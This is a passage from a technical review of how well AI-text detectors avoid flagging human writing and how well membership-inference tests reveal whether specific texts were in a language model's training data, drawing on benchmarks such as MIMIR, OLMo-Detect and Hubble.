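Developers can also train a neural network to classify text as human or machine, using labeled examples of each. This doesn't require computing perplexity. Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in 2026, describes Pangram as a trained classifier that doesn't use perplexity. Pangram's developers rely on hard-negative mining, in which they find human texts that the detector wrongly flags and train it further on them. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes GPTZero as a classifier that works through a document sentence by sentence, while Epoch AI says it is based on perplexity and burstiness.

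A network may still learn to rely on predictability without being told to. *MAGE* (2023) trained detectors on human writing from ten datasets and on the output of 27 language models. When it left one kind of writing out of training, its best detector mislabelled 61.95% of the human texts of that kind. The human texts the detector got wrong had much lower perplexity than the ones it got right. It mislabelled short everyday stories and news summaries most often.

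That detector still ranked texts well, with an AUC of 0.93, so its threshold caused much of the error. Resetting the threshold with 0.1% of the data from the relevant sources (four texts, in one case) raised the share of human texts labelled correctly from 38% to 83%, but lowered the share of machine texts caught from 99% to 81%.

### Recognizing a text and generalizing to new writers

If a developer adds the Constitution to a detector's training examples with the label "human", the detector will probably classify it correctly. But that doesn't show how the detector would classify an unpublished letter in the same style. Auditors therefore need two tests, one on famous texts and one on human writing that the detector's developers are unlikely to have used.

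The closest to a large test on canonical text is Jabarian and Imas's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). It uses 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 1,000 from pre-2000 novels on Project Gutenberg, a source that developers often repeat in training. Epoch AI used 495 passages from before 2022 by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite, tested two detectors on 200 human texts from before 2022, including 50 Wikipedia pages.

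| Human text | Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gutenberg novels (Jabarian and Imas) | 1,000 | 0% | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Fiction (Epoch AI) | 165 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Blogs (Epoch AI) | 165 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Scientific writing (Epoch AI) | 165 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Wikipedia pages (*Synthetic Sources?*) | 50 | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The results are far better than those of 2023, though small samples leave room for error. Zero flags on 50 Wikipedia pages is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. Zero on Epoch AI's 495 passages is compatible with about 0.6%, or somewhat more because each author contributed five passages. Jabarian and Imas also gave the detectors an advantage by choosing each one's threshold separately for each genre, using the same passages on which they then measured errors.

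Training alone doesn't explain the improvement. Jabarian and Imas included an open classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language model. Its developers had trained the classifier on GPT-2 output, yet it flagged 53% of the novel excerpts and 78% of the news articles.

Originality.ai flagged 0.25% of the Gutenberg excerpts but 10% of the more recently published fiction in Epoch AI's study. Originality.ai's developers may have used Gutenberg novels as examples of human writing, in which case the lower rate would partly reflect recognition. The comparison can't establish this, because the two studies also used different versions of the detector and different thresholds. None of these studies set out to test the most widely copied passages, such as scripture, constitutions and licence texts.

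Evidence on unfamiliar writing is more direct. Admissions essays from before ChatGPT are mostly private, so neither language models nor detectors are likely to have trained on them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram very rarely mislabel these essays as "AI". The false-positive rates rise, especially for Pangram, if "mixed" labels also count as a sign of AI use. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), neither detector flagged any of the original research abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

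Despite these low rates, detectors still don't completely separate the two kinds of writing. When Epoch AI showed a model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style, Pangram failed to flag 10% of the results and GPTZero 11%. Both missed about a quarter of the imitations of scientific writing.

### False positives across the web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement of false positives. It tested two detectors on web pages from 2019 to 2021 and counted every flag as a false positive, because few websites used language models then. The detectors were Binoculars and a trained classifier that Pangram's developers had released openly, with thresholds that gave a 1% false-positive rate on English benchmark texts.

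| English pages from before 2022 | Pages | Binoculars | Open Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,336,683 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| .com sites | 829,996 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| .gov sites | 19,931 | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| .edu sites | 15,849 | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| 500 to 900 characters | 270,147 | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 727,671 | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| Most heavily linked sites | 247,784 | 3.8% | 7.9% |

Binoculars makes more mistakes on government and university pages, which fits the idea that formal prose looks machine-written, though differences in page length may contribute. It also makes five times as many mistakes on short pages as on long ones. A short text has fewer words that could differ from the models' top predictions, so its score varies more by chance.

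The open Pangram model's false positives cluster within websites, and Visokay and colleagues suspect that it reacts to site templates. If so, repeated forms can cause false positives even in a trained detector that doesn't measure perplexity. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, so this isn't a weakness of trained detectors in general.

Binoculars and the open Pangram model rarely agree on which human pages to flag. Across 1.77 million pages, including some partly in other languages, both flagged 5,278, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Requiring both flags would therefore wrongly flag about 0.3% of pages. This comparison may overstate the detectors' independence, because one does worse on short pages and the other on long ones, which could hide some overlap among pages of the same length. Requiring agreement also gives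 little protection to very famous texts such as the Constitution, which two different tools flagged in 2023.

### Calibrating on old Wikipedia articles

Detection thresholds don't carry over from benchmarks, so an auditor can set them using the kind of text being judged. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) set thresholds at which GPTZero and Binoculars would each flag about 1% of 2,965 English articles from before March 2022. At those thresholds, GPTZero flagged 5.4% of 2,909 articles created in August 2024, and Binoculars flagged 3.3%.

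This largely removes the average bias against encyclopedic prose, because the old articles serve as the baseline. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) shows the same benefit on Kazakh text. Detectors calibrated to flag 1% of one set of human passages flagged 0.6% to 1.4% of new ones, while one public detector at its default threshold flagged 81.4%.

But moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, so the false positives are still the human-written articles that look most machine-like. Brooks and colleagues found that GPTZero tended to give slightly higher scores to older English pages with more edits. Even if the average false positive rate is 1%, it can therefore be higher on the polished, heavily edited pages that other sites are most likely to copy.

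Old articles are also more likely than new ones to have been in the training data of the models Binoculars uses. These are Falcon models, which were trained on Wikipedia, and Binoculars tends to give machine-like scores to text its models have seen. Keeping false positives at 1% on the old articles therefore requires a stricter threshold than unseen articles would. At that threshold, Binoculars will probably flag fewer than 1% of new human-written articles and miss more of the machine-written ones. Brooks and colleagues present their estimate as a lower bound, which is correct if this is the main difference between the two sets.

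The overlap between the tools supports the conclusion that the increase is real. Both tools flagged 45 of the new articles, whereas chance would have produced about 5 shared flags. Among the old articles, one tool flagged 39 and the other 31, with none in common. That is weak evidence of independence, because chance would have produced only 0.4 shared flags.

Calibration works better for estimating totals than for judging single pages. Suppose a detector flags 73% of machine-written pages and 3% of human-written ones, and it flags 6% of the pages in a collection. The machine-written share is then (6 − 3)/(73 − 3), or about 4.3%. That estimate is sound if the two error rates are right, but nearly half of the flagged pages are human-written.

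### Source code and a model of human writing

Program code has low entropy throughout, because syntax and convention leave few choices for the next token. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) compared 2,541 human files with 11,773 that language models had written or altered. Binoculars had an average AUC of 0.488, slightly worse than guessing. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 0.4% of the files with machine-written code. The five other likelihood scores tested did about as badly, while classifiers trained on labelled code had average AUCs between 0.72 and 0.82. Human programmers evidently write code that is about as predictable as a model's, so likelihood scores barely distinguish the two.

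Their own method makes two copies of one code model, then trains one further on human-written files and the other on machine-written files. Each token's score is its log probability under the machine copy minus its log probability under the human copy. If both copies give a token in a standard import statement a probability of 0.99, the score is zero and the token is not evidence for either source. In the Binoculars example, the same token gave a ratio of 0.10, which is strong evidence that a machine wrote it.

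The human copy estimates how likely people are to write the same thing, which Binoculars does not do. The average AUC rose to 0.838, and to 0.853 with another classifier that examines blocks of lines. With thresholds set on other data for a 1% false-positive rate, the full method flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of 19,445 files from repositories that predate 2022. A licence header that both copies have memorized should not be evidence of either human or machine authorship. The same reasoning applies to the Constitution, but Xu and colleagues tested only code.

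## Why membership tests struggle with encyclopedias, code and mathematics

Researchers can measure a detector's false positives on human writing from before 2022. To measure a membership test's accuracy, they need texts that a model trained on and similar texts that it didn't. The second kind is harder to find because developers try to collect everything from the sources they value most.

### Old articles and new articles

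One solution is to take non-members from text written after the model's training data was collected. WikiMIA, a benchmark that Shi, Ajith and colleagues introduced with Min-K%, takes its members from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and its non-members from pages written in 2023 or later. If a model's training data was collected between those dates, the labels are probably right. But the two groups also differ in topic and vocabulary, and a page about a 2023 event can be identified as a non-member from the event's date alone.

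Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed how much this reveals in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, to separate the two groups without querying a language model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, report that it caught 94.7% of the members on WikiMIA at a 5% false-positive rate, far more than the best membership test did. A high score on WikiMIA is therefore weak evidence that a test detects whether a text was in the training data.

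*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* isolates the effect of article date. The researchers tested Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, using the Pile's Wikipedia articles as members. On the largest model, the reference ratio's AUC was 0.579 when the non-members came from the same copy of Wikipedia, and rose to 0.796 when they were articles created from August 2023 onward. A loss threshold that flagged 5% of these new articles flagged 23.8% of the unseen older ones. An auditor who calibrated on recent articles would therefore wrongly accuse a developer of training on older ones nearly five times as often as intended.

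*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung et al., 2025) introduces WikiMIA-2024 Hard, a benchmark designed to remove the difference in topic. It pairs two versions of the same article's summary, one from the end of 2016 (the member) and one from 2024 or later (the non-member). The two versions must differ by a minimum number of edits, and their lengths can differ by no more than 20%.

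Using old and new versions of the same Wikipedia article as members and non-members makes the topics nearly identical but the labels less certain. Suppose one editor rewrote a summary in 2018 and another changed one sentence in 2024. A model trained on a 2023 copy of Wikipedia would have seen almost all of the 2024 version, the supposed non-member, and might have seen the pre-2018 version, the supposed member, only through old mirror sites.

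### Held-out text that a model has partly seen

MIMIR, the benchmark from *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, avoids the date problem by drawing members from the Pile's training files and non-members from its test files. It discards a test passage only if more than 80% of its 13-grams occur in the training data. In 2024, five common scores did little better than guessing at telling members from non-members. For models of up to 12 billion parameters, AUC exceeded 0.6 only on GitHub code.

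The researchers then measured the share of each held-out text's 7-grams (runs of seven words) that also occur in the training data. They repeated the tests, limiting the non-members to texts with an overlap of 20% or less.

| Source | Average 7-gram overlap of held-out text | Best AUC, ordinary non-members | Best AUC, low-overlap non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.5% | 0.579 | 0.677 |
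| arXiv | 39.3% | 0.555 | 0.787 |
| PubMed Central | 41.0% | 0.559 | 0.792 |
| DM Mathematics | 72.8% | 0.512 | not tested |
| GitHub | 76.9% | 0.690 | 0.908 |

(The paper also gives 39.3% for Wikipedia in another passage.) For a model trained on the Pile, a held-out GitHub file is a non-member, but about three-quarters of its seven-word phrases appear in the training data. Those phrases affect the file's likelihood score wherever the model learned them, so the score can't cleanly separate the file from a member.

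The AUCs in the last column are higher because the non-members changed, not because the tests improved. The model, the members and the scores are the same. The strict filter keeps the held-out texts that least resemble the training data, and these are harder for the model to predict. Suppose 950 of 1,000 unseen code files begin with a standard licence notice and a filter discards them for overlap. A test can then distinguish the other 50 from ordinary training files just by detecting the licence notice.

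The researchers suspect that even MIMIR's lenient filter had this effect on GitHub. Code repeats copyright notices, function definitions and HTML tags so often that many ordinary files exceed 80% overlap, and the files left after filtering tend to be unusual. If so, the AUC of 0.690 isn't evidence that membership is easier to detect in code.

Membership tests can also miss near-copies of training text. In one experiment, researchers replaced about 5% of the tokens in training passages with plausible alternatives. A loss threshold that flagged 10% of non-members as training data flagged only 2.5% of the altered arXiv passages and 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia passages. By this test, the slightly edited copies looked less like training data than text the model had never been trained on. The effect may be weaker for near-duplicates written by people, because automatic substitutions make a passage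 less natural.

### How OLMo-Detect aligns the two groups

OLMo-Detect (Shi et al., October 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to make members and non-members comparable. It covers nine sources from OLMo 2's pretraining, mid-training and post-training (the last phase, when developers train a model to follow instructions).

The non-members come from held-out files, or from parts of a source that OLMo 2's developers didn't use. Where the developers had rejected material for low quality, Shi and colleagues took non-members from just below the quality cutoff and members from just above it. The web pages in the two groups have average quality scores of 0.01809 and 0.01811. The researchers then applied the 20% limit on 13-gram overlap described earlier, which left an average overlap of 5.31%.

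Next, they chose members to match the surviving non-members. They used simulated annealing, a search procedure that starts with a random set of candidates and swaps texts in and out over 10 million steps, mostly keeping swaps that make the two groups more alike. The final groups have the same number of texts, and their total token counts are within 250 of each other. The search also matched word frequencies, and dates where the source records them, as closely as it could. To check the result, the researchers trained a bag-of-words classifier on each source. Its AUC stayed between 0.48 and 0.52, so vocabulary no longer distinguishes members from non-members.

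On this benchmark, Shi and colleagues tested 15 methods that need no labelled examples on OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The zlib ratio did best, with an average AUC of 0.68. DC-PDD reached 0.67, Min-K% 0.66, plain perplexity 0.65 and Min-K%++ 0.56. Three other methods learn from labelled members and non-members. The best of them also reached 0.68, but its AUC fell to 0.61 on sources absent from its training examples.

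### Which kinds of text are easiest to detect

Results differ widely between types of data, which the averages don't show. The AUCs below are means across the four model sizes and the methods that reached at least 0.60 overall.

| Data | AUC | Copies of each member in training |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K questions, with worked examples in front | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| GSM8K questions and answers | 0.88 | 6 |
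| MATH questions, with worked examples in front | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| Java code | 0.64 | 1 |
| General web pages | 0.62 | 9 |
| Stack Overflow | 0.61 | 6 |
| Math Stack Exchange | 0.61 | 6 |
| Python code | 0.59 | 1 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.57 | 1 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 | 1.12 |

Membership tests detect the curated collections GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (harder competition problems) far more easily than anything else. On two OLMo 3 models, the best five methods had AUCs between 0.95 and 1.00 on GSM8K. Forum answers and web pages about mathematics are no easier to detect than other text, so mathematical content alone doesn't explain why GSM8K and MATH are so easy to detect.

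Shi and colleagues also reject repetition as the explanation, since web pages have nine copies each but a lower AUC than the MATH questions. Stack Exchange and GSM8K are a closer comparison. OLMo 2 trained on both in the same phase and the same number of times, yet the AUC is 0.61 for Stack Exchange and 0.88 for GSM8K.

The copy counts may still understate the model's exposure to the curated questions. The figure of 1.25 equals the average number of reinforcement-learning passes over GSM8K, so it seems to omit the mid-training passes over the same questions in another format. OLMo 2's mid-training data also includes part of MetaMath, a set of rewritten training questions from GSM8K and MATH. The held-out test questions have no such rewrites, so the rewrites of the members could account for some of the difference.

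Rigid formats can also reverse a test's ranking. One method, ReCaLL, puts known non-members in front of the text being tested and measures how the text's likelihood changes. It assumes that adding these non-members will lower the likelihood of members more than non-members. On GSM8K, the added problems instead serve as examples of the format and help the model predict members. The method's AUC was 0.10, so it ranked a non-member above a member 90% of the time.

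### Dropping the alignment

To measure how much the alignment matters, Shi and colleagues made a second version of the benchmark for seven of the nine sources. They kept the non-members and replaced the aligned members with random ones, matching only the number of texts and tokens. The random academic papers were nearly nine years older on average, and the random web pages had a mean quality score of 0.131 instead of 0.018.

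Every method's AUC changed significantly on at least three sources, by as much as 0.42. The direction of the change was unpredictable. On mathematical web pages, the AUC rose by 0.29 for perplexity and fell by 0.31 for the zlib ratio. A researcher who used random members would reach a different conclusion about which score works better, and couldn't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount from every result.

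### The sources without valid non-members

OLMo-Detect has no results for Wikipedia because Shi and colleagues found no unseen text that matched the Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles in OLMo 2's training data. Articles written later would bring back the problem of differing dates, and articles from another encyclopedia would differ in style and subject.

Held-out files existed for arXiv papers and for Algebraic Stack, the collection of mathematical proofs and code, but none passed the overlap filter. For the arXiv papers, the overlap could plausibly come from real copies as well as shared phrasing, because OLMo 2 also trained on a separate collection of academic papers and on web pages that could contain the same text.

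Heavy representation thus leaves fewer possible non-members at each step. Developers use as much of a valued source as they can, which leaves few unseen documents. Other sites copy those documents, so a held-out file may still enter the training data from elsewhere. Even a new document shares phrases with similar older ones. The filter then removes the typical documents first, because they resemble the largest number of other documents.

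Java makes up more of OLMo 2's training data than Python does, but only 56 Java files remained as non-members. They total about 22,000 tokens, compared with about 217,000 for most sources in the benchmark. The AUC of 0.64 measures how well tests separate those 56 files from members chosen to resemble them, so it may not apply to an ordinary Java file with a licence header and common imports.

The alignment also leaves one difference between members and non-members, because the overlap filter applies only to non-members. Each member web page occurs nine times in the training data, whereas a non-member with even one full copy there would have failed the filter. The members therefore come from more widely copied text. A bag-of-words check can't detect this, because a page's vocabulary doesn't show how many other sites carry it. Some of the AUC of 0.62 on web pages may come from this difference.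 Removing it would require members whose phrases are also rare in the rest of the corpus.

Wang and colleagues make a related objection to MIMIR, which compares test passages with the training data but not with one another. If two near-copies of a rare document are both in the training files, deduplication leaves only one, but if both are in the test files, both remain. The two groups then have different distributions even though the original split was random. They cite Meeus and colleagues, who found that a bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of 0.86 on some of MIMIR's splits. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers deduplicate the whole corpus before dividing it at random.

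### Splitting the data at a checkpoint

For models that already exist, CheckMIABench uses a different random division. Developers shuffle the training data before they start, and some publish both the order and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. Wang and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from near the end of the first pass over the data. They used text from before each checkpoint as members and text from after it as non-members. Because the order was random, the two groups should have the same mix of dates, topics and familiar phrases without a filter.

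Four blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on this split, which supports that claim. Six membership tests had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on five models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly above 0.5.

This result confirms the near-chance scores of 2024 with a cleaner comparison, but it pools all the sources in the Pile. Suppose a test ranked 5% of members above 90% of non-members and did no better than guessing on the rest. Its overall AUC would be 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.52. With a standard error of about 0.013, the experiment couldn't distinguish that from 0.50. A test could therefore work on one small source, such as a set of curated questions, without noticeably changing the overall AUC.

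OLMo-Detect reports a higher average for the zlib ratio, 0.68 compared with 0.50 on the Pythia models, partly because it includes curated mathematics. On OLMo 2's pretraining sources alone, the average is 0.59. A gap remains between models of similar size, with 0.57 for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and 0.50 for its Pythia counterpart. The one-sided overlap filter could explain this gap, but the models and texts also differ.

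The conflict with Hayes and colleagues is easier to resolve. Their attack, LiRA, reached AUCs of up to 0.699 after a single training pass, so training does leave a detectable trace. The six tests in CheckMIABench score a text without retraining any models, so their failure shows only that tests of this kind miss it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the LiRA result but say they lacked the resources to run the attack on their benchmark.

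LiRA also avoids the shortage of non-members. Hayes and colleagues trained the reference models on random subsets of the data, so each text serves as its own control, and its topic, date and style don't bias the comparison. Of the 1,000 texts the attack rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. Repetition made detection easier, raising AUC from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

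Hayes and colleagues used only C4 and give no separate results for encyclopedic text, code or mathematics. In principle, an experimenter could apply this design to Wikipedia articles or licence headers without having to find ones the model had not seen. Even then, the attack would reveal little about a single copy of a passage that has thousands of other copies, as in the earlier example of the famous text.

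## What controlled training runs show about repetition and similar documents

Researchers who control a model's training data can put one of two similar documents into training and leave the other out, so they don't have to search for comparable non-members. If they also train a second model on the same data without the added document, they can measure that document's effect by comparing the two models.

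In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) came close to this with OLMo 2 1B. They repeated the model's mid-training on 50 billion tokens, using the starting checkpoint, the data and the random seed for the data's order that the Allen Institute for AI had released. The new run could therefore use the same text in the same order, except where the team swapped in its own documents, which took up about 0.2% of the run's 4,096-token chunks. The institute's released model served as the control.

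### One document in, its partner out

The team assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. Both documents in a pair came from the same source, had similar lengths, and were about equally predictable to the model before mid-training. The team randomly chose one document from each pair for the new run, so the chosen documents (the members) don't differ systematically from the others in topic or style.

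For each document, the researchers calculated a gain:

gain = (average log-probability per token in the new model) − (the same average in the control)

They then subtracted the partner's gain from the inserted document's gain. The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once. The team had removed any of these documents that shared a run of 40 or more words with OLMo 2's training data.

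Inserted documents gained 0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token more than their partners, which is equivalent to raising the probability of each correct token by about 2.2%, for example from 0.2000 to 0.2045. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so a single exposure clearly affects the model.

### Why the average effect doesn't identify a document

An auditor with one suspect document has no held-out partner, chosen by coin flip, whose gain can be subtracted, so the document's gain has to stand out from those of non-members in general, which vary widely. The held-out partners gained 0.0243 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0286, although neither model had trained on them. The inserted documents gained about 0.0464 on average. If non-members' gains followed a bell curve, the threshold for flagging only 1% of them would be about 0.091, roughly twice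 the average member's gain.

The measured results are similarly weak. A test that compares the two models has an AUC of 0.767 but catches only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If an auditor applies it to 100,000 documents, 200 of which (0.2%) are members, it will flag about 8 members and 998 non-members, so only about 0.8% of the flagged documents will be members. If half the documents are members, about 79% of the flagged documents will be.

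Longer documents help only up to a point. On a set of arXiv papers, the AUC was 0.587 when the test used the first 16 tokens and 0.726 when it used the first 4,096, but the rest of the paper added only 0.003. Using more tokens averages out the noise from individual words, but for arXiv papers that noise accounts for just 9% of the variation between pairs. Most of the rest comes from differences in how much whole documents move, which using more tokens doesn't reduce.

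These figures also depend on a control that no outsider would have. With only the new model, plain loss had an AUC of 0.519 and the zlib ratio 0.517. Subtracting the score of the published checkpoint from before mid-training raised the AUC for loss to 0.603. Using a run trained on the control's data in a different random order gave an AUC of 0.745, nearly as high as with the control. An auditor could therefore use a different seed, but would need data very close to the original.

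The zlib ratio's average of 0.68 on OLMo-Detect looks less impressive beside these results. Some of that score may reflect how predictable the texts were to the model, because the benchmark didn't match members and non-members on that. The two studies also used different texts, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

Later training weakens detection but does not remove the effect. Banaei and colleagues put both models through OLMo 2's full post-training recipe, and 89% of the average effect remained. Detection AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, partly because the documents with the largest gains changed.

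### From one copy to 32

The team inserted some arXiv papers more than once.

| Copies | Average effect (nats per token) | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |
| 16 | 0.3281 | not stated |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 100% |

The average effect grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, and most members become detectable somewhere between four and eight copies. From one copy to eight, the average effect rises about sevenfold, while its standard deviation across papers roughly doubles. The detection rates are approximate because one or two held-out papers set the threshold, since each row from two to 16 copies uses about 100 pairs and the last row uses 40.

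Even with eight copies, a flag is weak evidence when members are rare. If 0.2% of papers were members, only 13% of flagged papers would be. The spacing of copies seems to matter little at this scale. Four copies packed into 1% of the run had an effect of 0.0757, compared with 0.0802 for four copies spread across the whole run.

A steady rise per token can produce a steep rise in how often a model generates a whole passage. Over 100 tokens, an effect of 0.0232 nats per token adds up to 2.3 nats, which makes the passage about ten times as probable. The eight-copy effect makes it about eight million times as probable. This helps explain why Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel's models generated ten-copy passages about 1,000 times as often as single-copy ones.

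### Documents that gain without being in training

The held-out partners' average gain of 0.0243 is an example of **domain spillover**, in which training on some documents raises the likelihood the model assigns to similar documents it hasn't seen. The size of this effect differs greatly between sources.

| Source | Gain of unseen documents | Extra gain from one inclusion | Total gain of included documents |
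|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.0421 | 0.0232 | 0.065 |
| Wikipedia | 0.0107 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.0066 | 0.0251 | 0.032 |

An unseen arXiv paper gained more from other papers in the training data than an included paper gained from its own inclusion. The unseen paper also gained more than a Stack Exchange post that the model had trained on, so an auditor who ranked all these documents by gain would tend to put unseen papers above posts from the training data.

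When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, their test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers makes the wrong conclusion more certain, because averaging reduces random variation but not the difference between the sources. When each text is paired with a similar one from the same source, 13 pairs are enough for a sound test of whether a model trained on a collection.

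Spillover also explains why a single threshold identifies so few members. The unseen arXiv papers have the highest scores among non-members, and a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes most Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts. When the team set a separate threshold for each group, the share of members identified rose from 3.8% to 16.5%.

About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, which is consistent with its large spillover. But more inserted tokens didn't always mean more spillover. The team inserted more tokens from edited Wikipedia pages than from ordinary ones, yet saw less spillover among the edited pages. The two runs also used different hardware settings, which could account for part of the shift. The 0.0421 figure is the effect of adding thousands of papers at once, and a single added paper would presumably affect the others far less.

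The same mechanism should operate whenever a developer gives a source more weight, as OLMo 2's developers did with Wikipedia in mid-training. An auditor comparing checkpoints from before and after that stage could find that the later one assigns a higher probability to an encyclopedia entry that was not in its training data, only because it had been trained on more encyclopedia entries.

Different versions of one document are more closely related than two papers from the same archive. The KTH team inserted papers into the training data as text derived from LaTeX source, then scored the same papers as text extracted from PDFs. The effect on the PDF version was about 35% of the effect on the LaTeX version, with a wide confidence interval of 10% to 53%. Training on one version therefore has some effect on the score of another, even where formatting and tokens differ.

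A model can memorize a passage almost as well when its duplicates contain small edits. For *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers inserted artificial passages, called trap sequences, into training data. With ten exact copies of a passage, a membership test had an average AUC of 0.90. Replacing four tokens in each duplicate reduced it only to 0.87. The model had combined fragments from slightly different versions, so a count of exact copies would have understated its exposure. A search for repeated stretches of 50 tokens would also have missed the duplicates if four or eight replacements were spaced evenly through the passage.

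### Wikipedia pages the model already knew

Banaei and colleagues also inserted Wikipedia pages that had already appeared in both the pretraining and mid-training data of OLMo 2. They paired each page with another page the model had already been trained on, so the test was to identify which of the two had one more copy in the new run. The AUC was 0.957. The table compares these pages with other documents inserted once, using a separate threshold for each group.

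| Inserted documents | Average effect | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange posts, unseen | 0.0251 | 0.962 | 52.0% |
| Wikipedia pages already in training | 0.0164 | 0.957 | 36.5% |
| Edited versions of known Wikipedia pages | 0.0179 | 0.950 | 17.7% |
| Wikipedia pages missing from the training snapshot | 0.0178 | 0.900 | 12.7% |
| Wikipedia pages created after the data cutoff | 0.0182 | 0.874 | 8.5% |
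| arXiv papers, unseen | 0.0232 | 0.718 | 5.5% |

This seems to contradict the likelihood ratio that Koike and colleagues derived, under which one more copy of a famous text is almost impossible to detect.

But the ratio assumes that the auditor doesn't know how many copies the rest of the training data contains, and chance variation in that number hides the extra copy. In the KTH experiment, the control trained on the same remaining data, so nearly all this variation cancels. Even for a text with 1,000 other copies, a perfect memorizer would show 1,001 in one run and 1,000 in the other, and the difference would be obvious. (The match wasn't quite perfect for the known pages. Some inserted documents displaced chunks that contained earlier versions of them, but this affected few pages and favoured neither side.)

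The pages also aren't famous texts, and a typical Wikipedia article probably has a handful of copies in the training data rather than thousands. With an expected count of 2, the same idealized calculation gives a best AUC of about 0.69, even for an auditor with no control model.

A high AUC also does not require earlier exposure. The unseen Stack Exchange posts have a slightly higher AUC than the known Wikipedia pages, and the extra copy had a smaller average effect on the known pages than inclusion had on any other group in the table. Both the posts and the pages are short and their gains vary little, so a small shift is easy to detect. Inclusion had a larger effect on the arXiv papers, but their gains vary far more, and some of that variation may come from uneven spillover.

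Known Wikipedia pages were nevertheless easier to detect than unseen ones. One possible reason is that their likelihood was already stable, so other sources changed it less and the effect of one more copy was easier to see. Edited Wikipedia pages that the team left out of the new run had an average gain of 0.0044, compared with 0.0107 for other unseen Wikipedia pages. An outsider can't use this advantage without a control that matches the rest of the training data.

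### The same scores at different copy counts

*Hubble* shows what repetition does to scores that use no control. Its developers trained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They randomly assigned each test passage to appear between 0 and 256 times, and removed web documents that matched the passages. The passages with no copies are therefore proper non-members. Here are the AUCs for plain loss on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens:

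| Text | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages from little-read Gutenberg books | 0.539 | 0.556 | 0.732 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Biographies built from a template | 0.538 | 0.652 | 0.897 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 0.529 | 0.628 | 0.857 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Loss is barely better than guessing at detecting whether a passage was in the training data when it was inserted once, but almost perfect when it was inserted 64 times. Combining all the inserted book passages gives an AUC of 0.629, which describes neither the rare passages nor the heavily repeated ones.

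Min-K%++ did best at low counts, with an AUC of 0.813 for book passages that appeared 16 times. But its AUC fell from 0.987 at 64 copies to 0.949 at 256, which is consistent with its formula working less well on heavily memorized text.

*Hubble* also tests the effect of a book's fame separately from the number of copies in the training data. Its developers inserted passages from popular and unpopular Gutenberg books, as measured by downloads. They expected the model to memorize the popular books better because other web pages discuss them. The smaller model showed no noticeable difference, and the larger one memorized the popular books only slightly better. Since the developers had removed documents that matched the passages, this suggests that discussion of a book contributes much less to memorization than copies of its text. Famous books could still be memorized in ordinary training, where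 the copies remain.

### Training choices that change the effect

Models memorize a passage less when the same number of copies appears in a larger training set. With identical insertions, *Hubble*'s 8-billion-parameter model memorized less on nearly all tasks when trained on 500 billion tokens than when trained on 100 billion. The 8-billion-parameter models also needed fewer copies to memorize a passage than the 1-billion-parameter models did. An auditor therefore cannot assume that sixteen copies of a passage will lead to the same amount of memorization in different models.

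Memorization also depends on when a passage appears in training. When *Hubble* inserted passages only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. Passages inserted only in the last quarter were memorized more strongly than passages with the same number of copies spread across the run.

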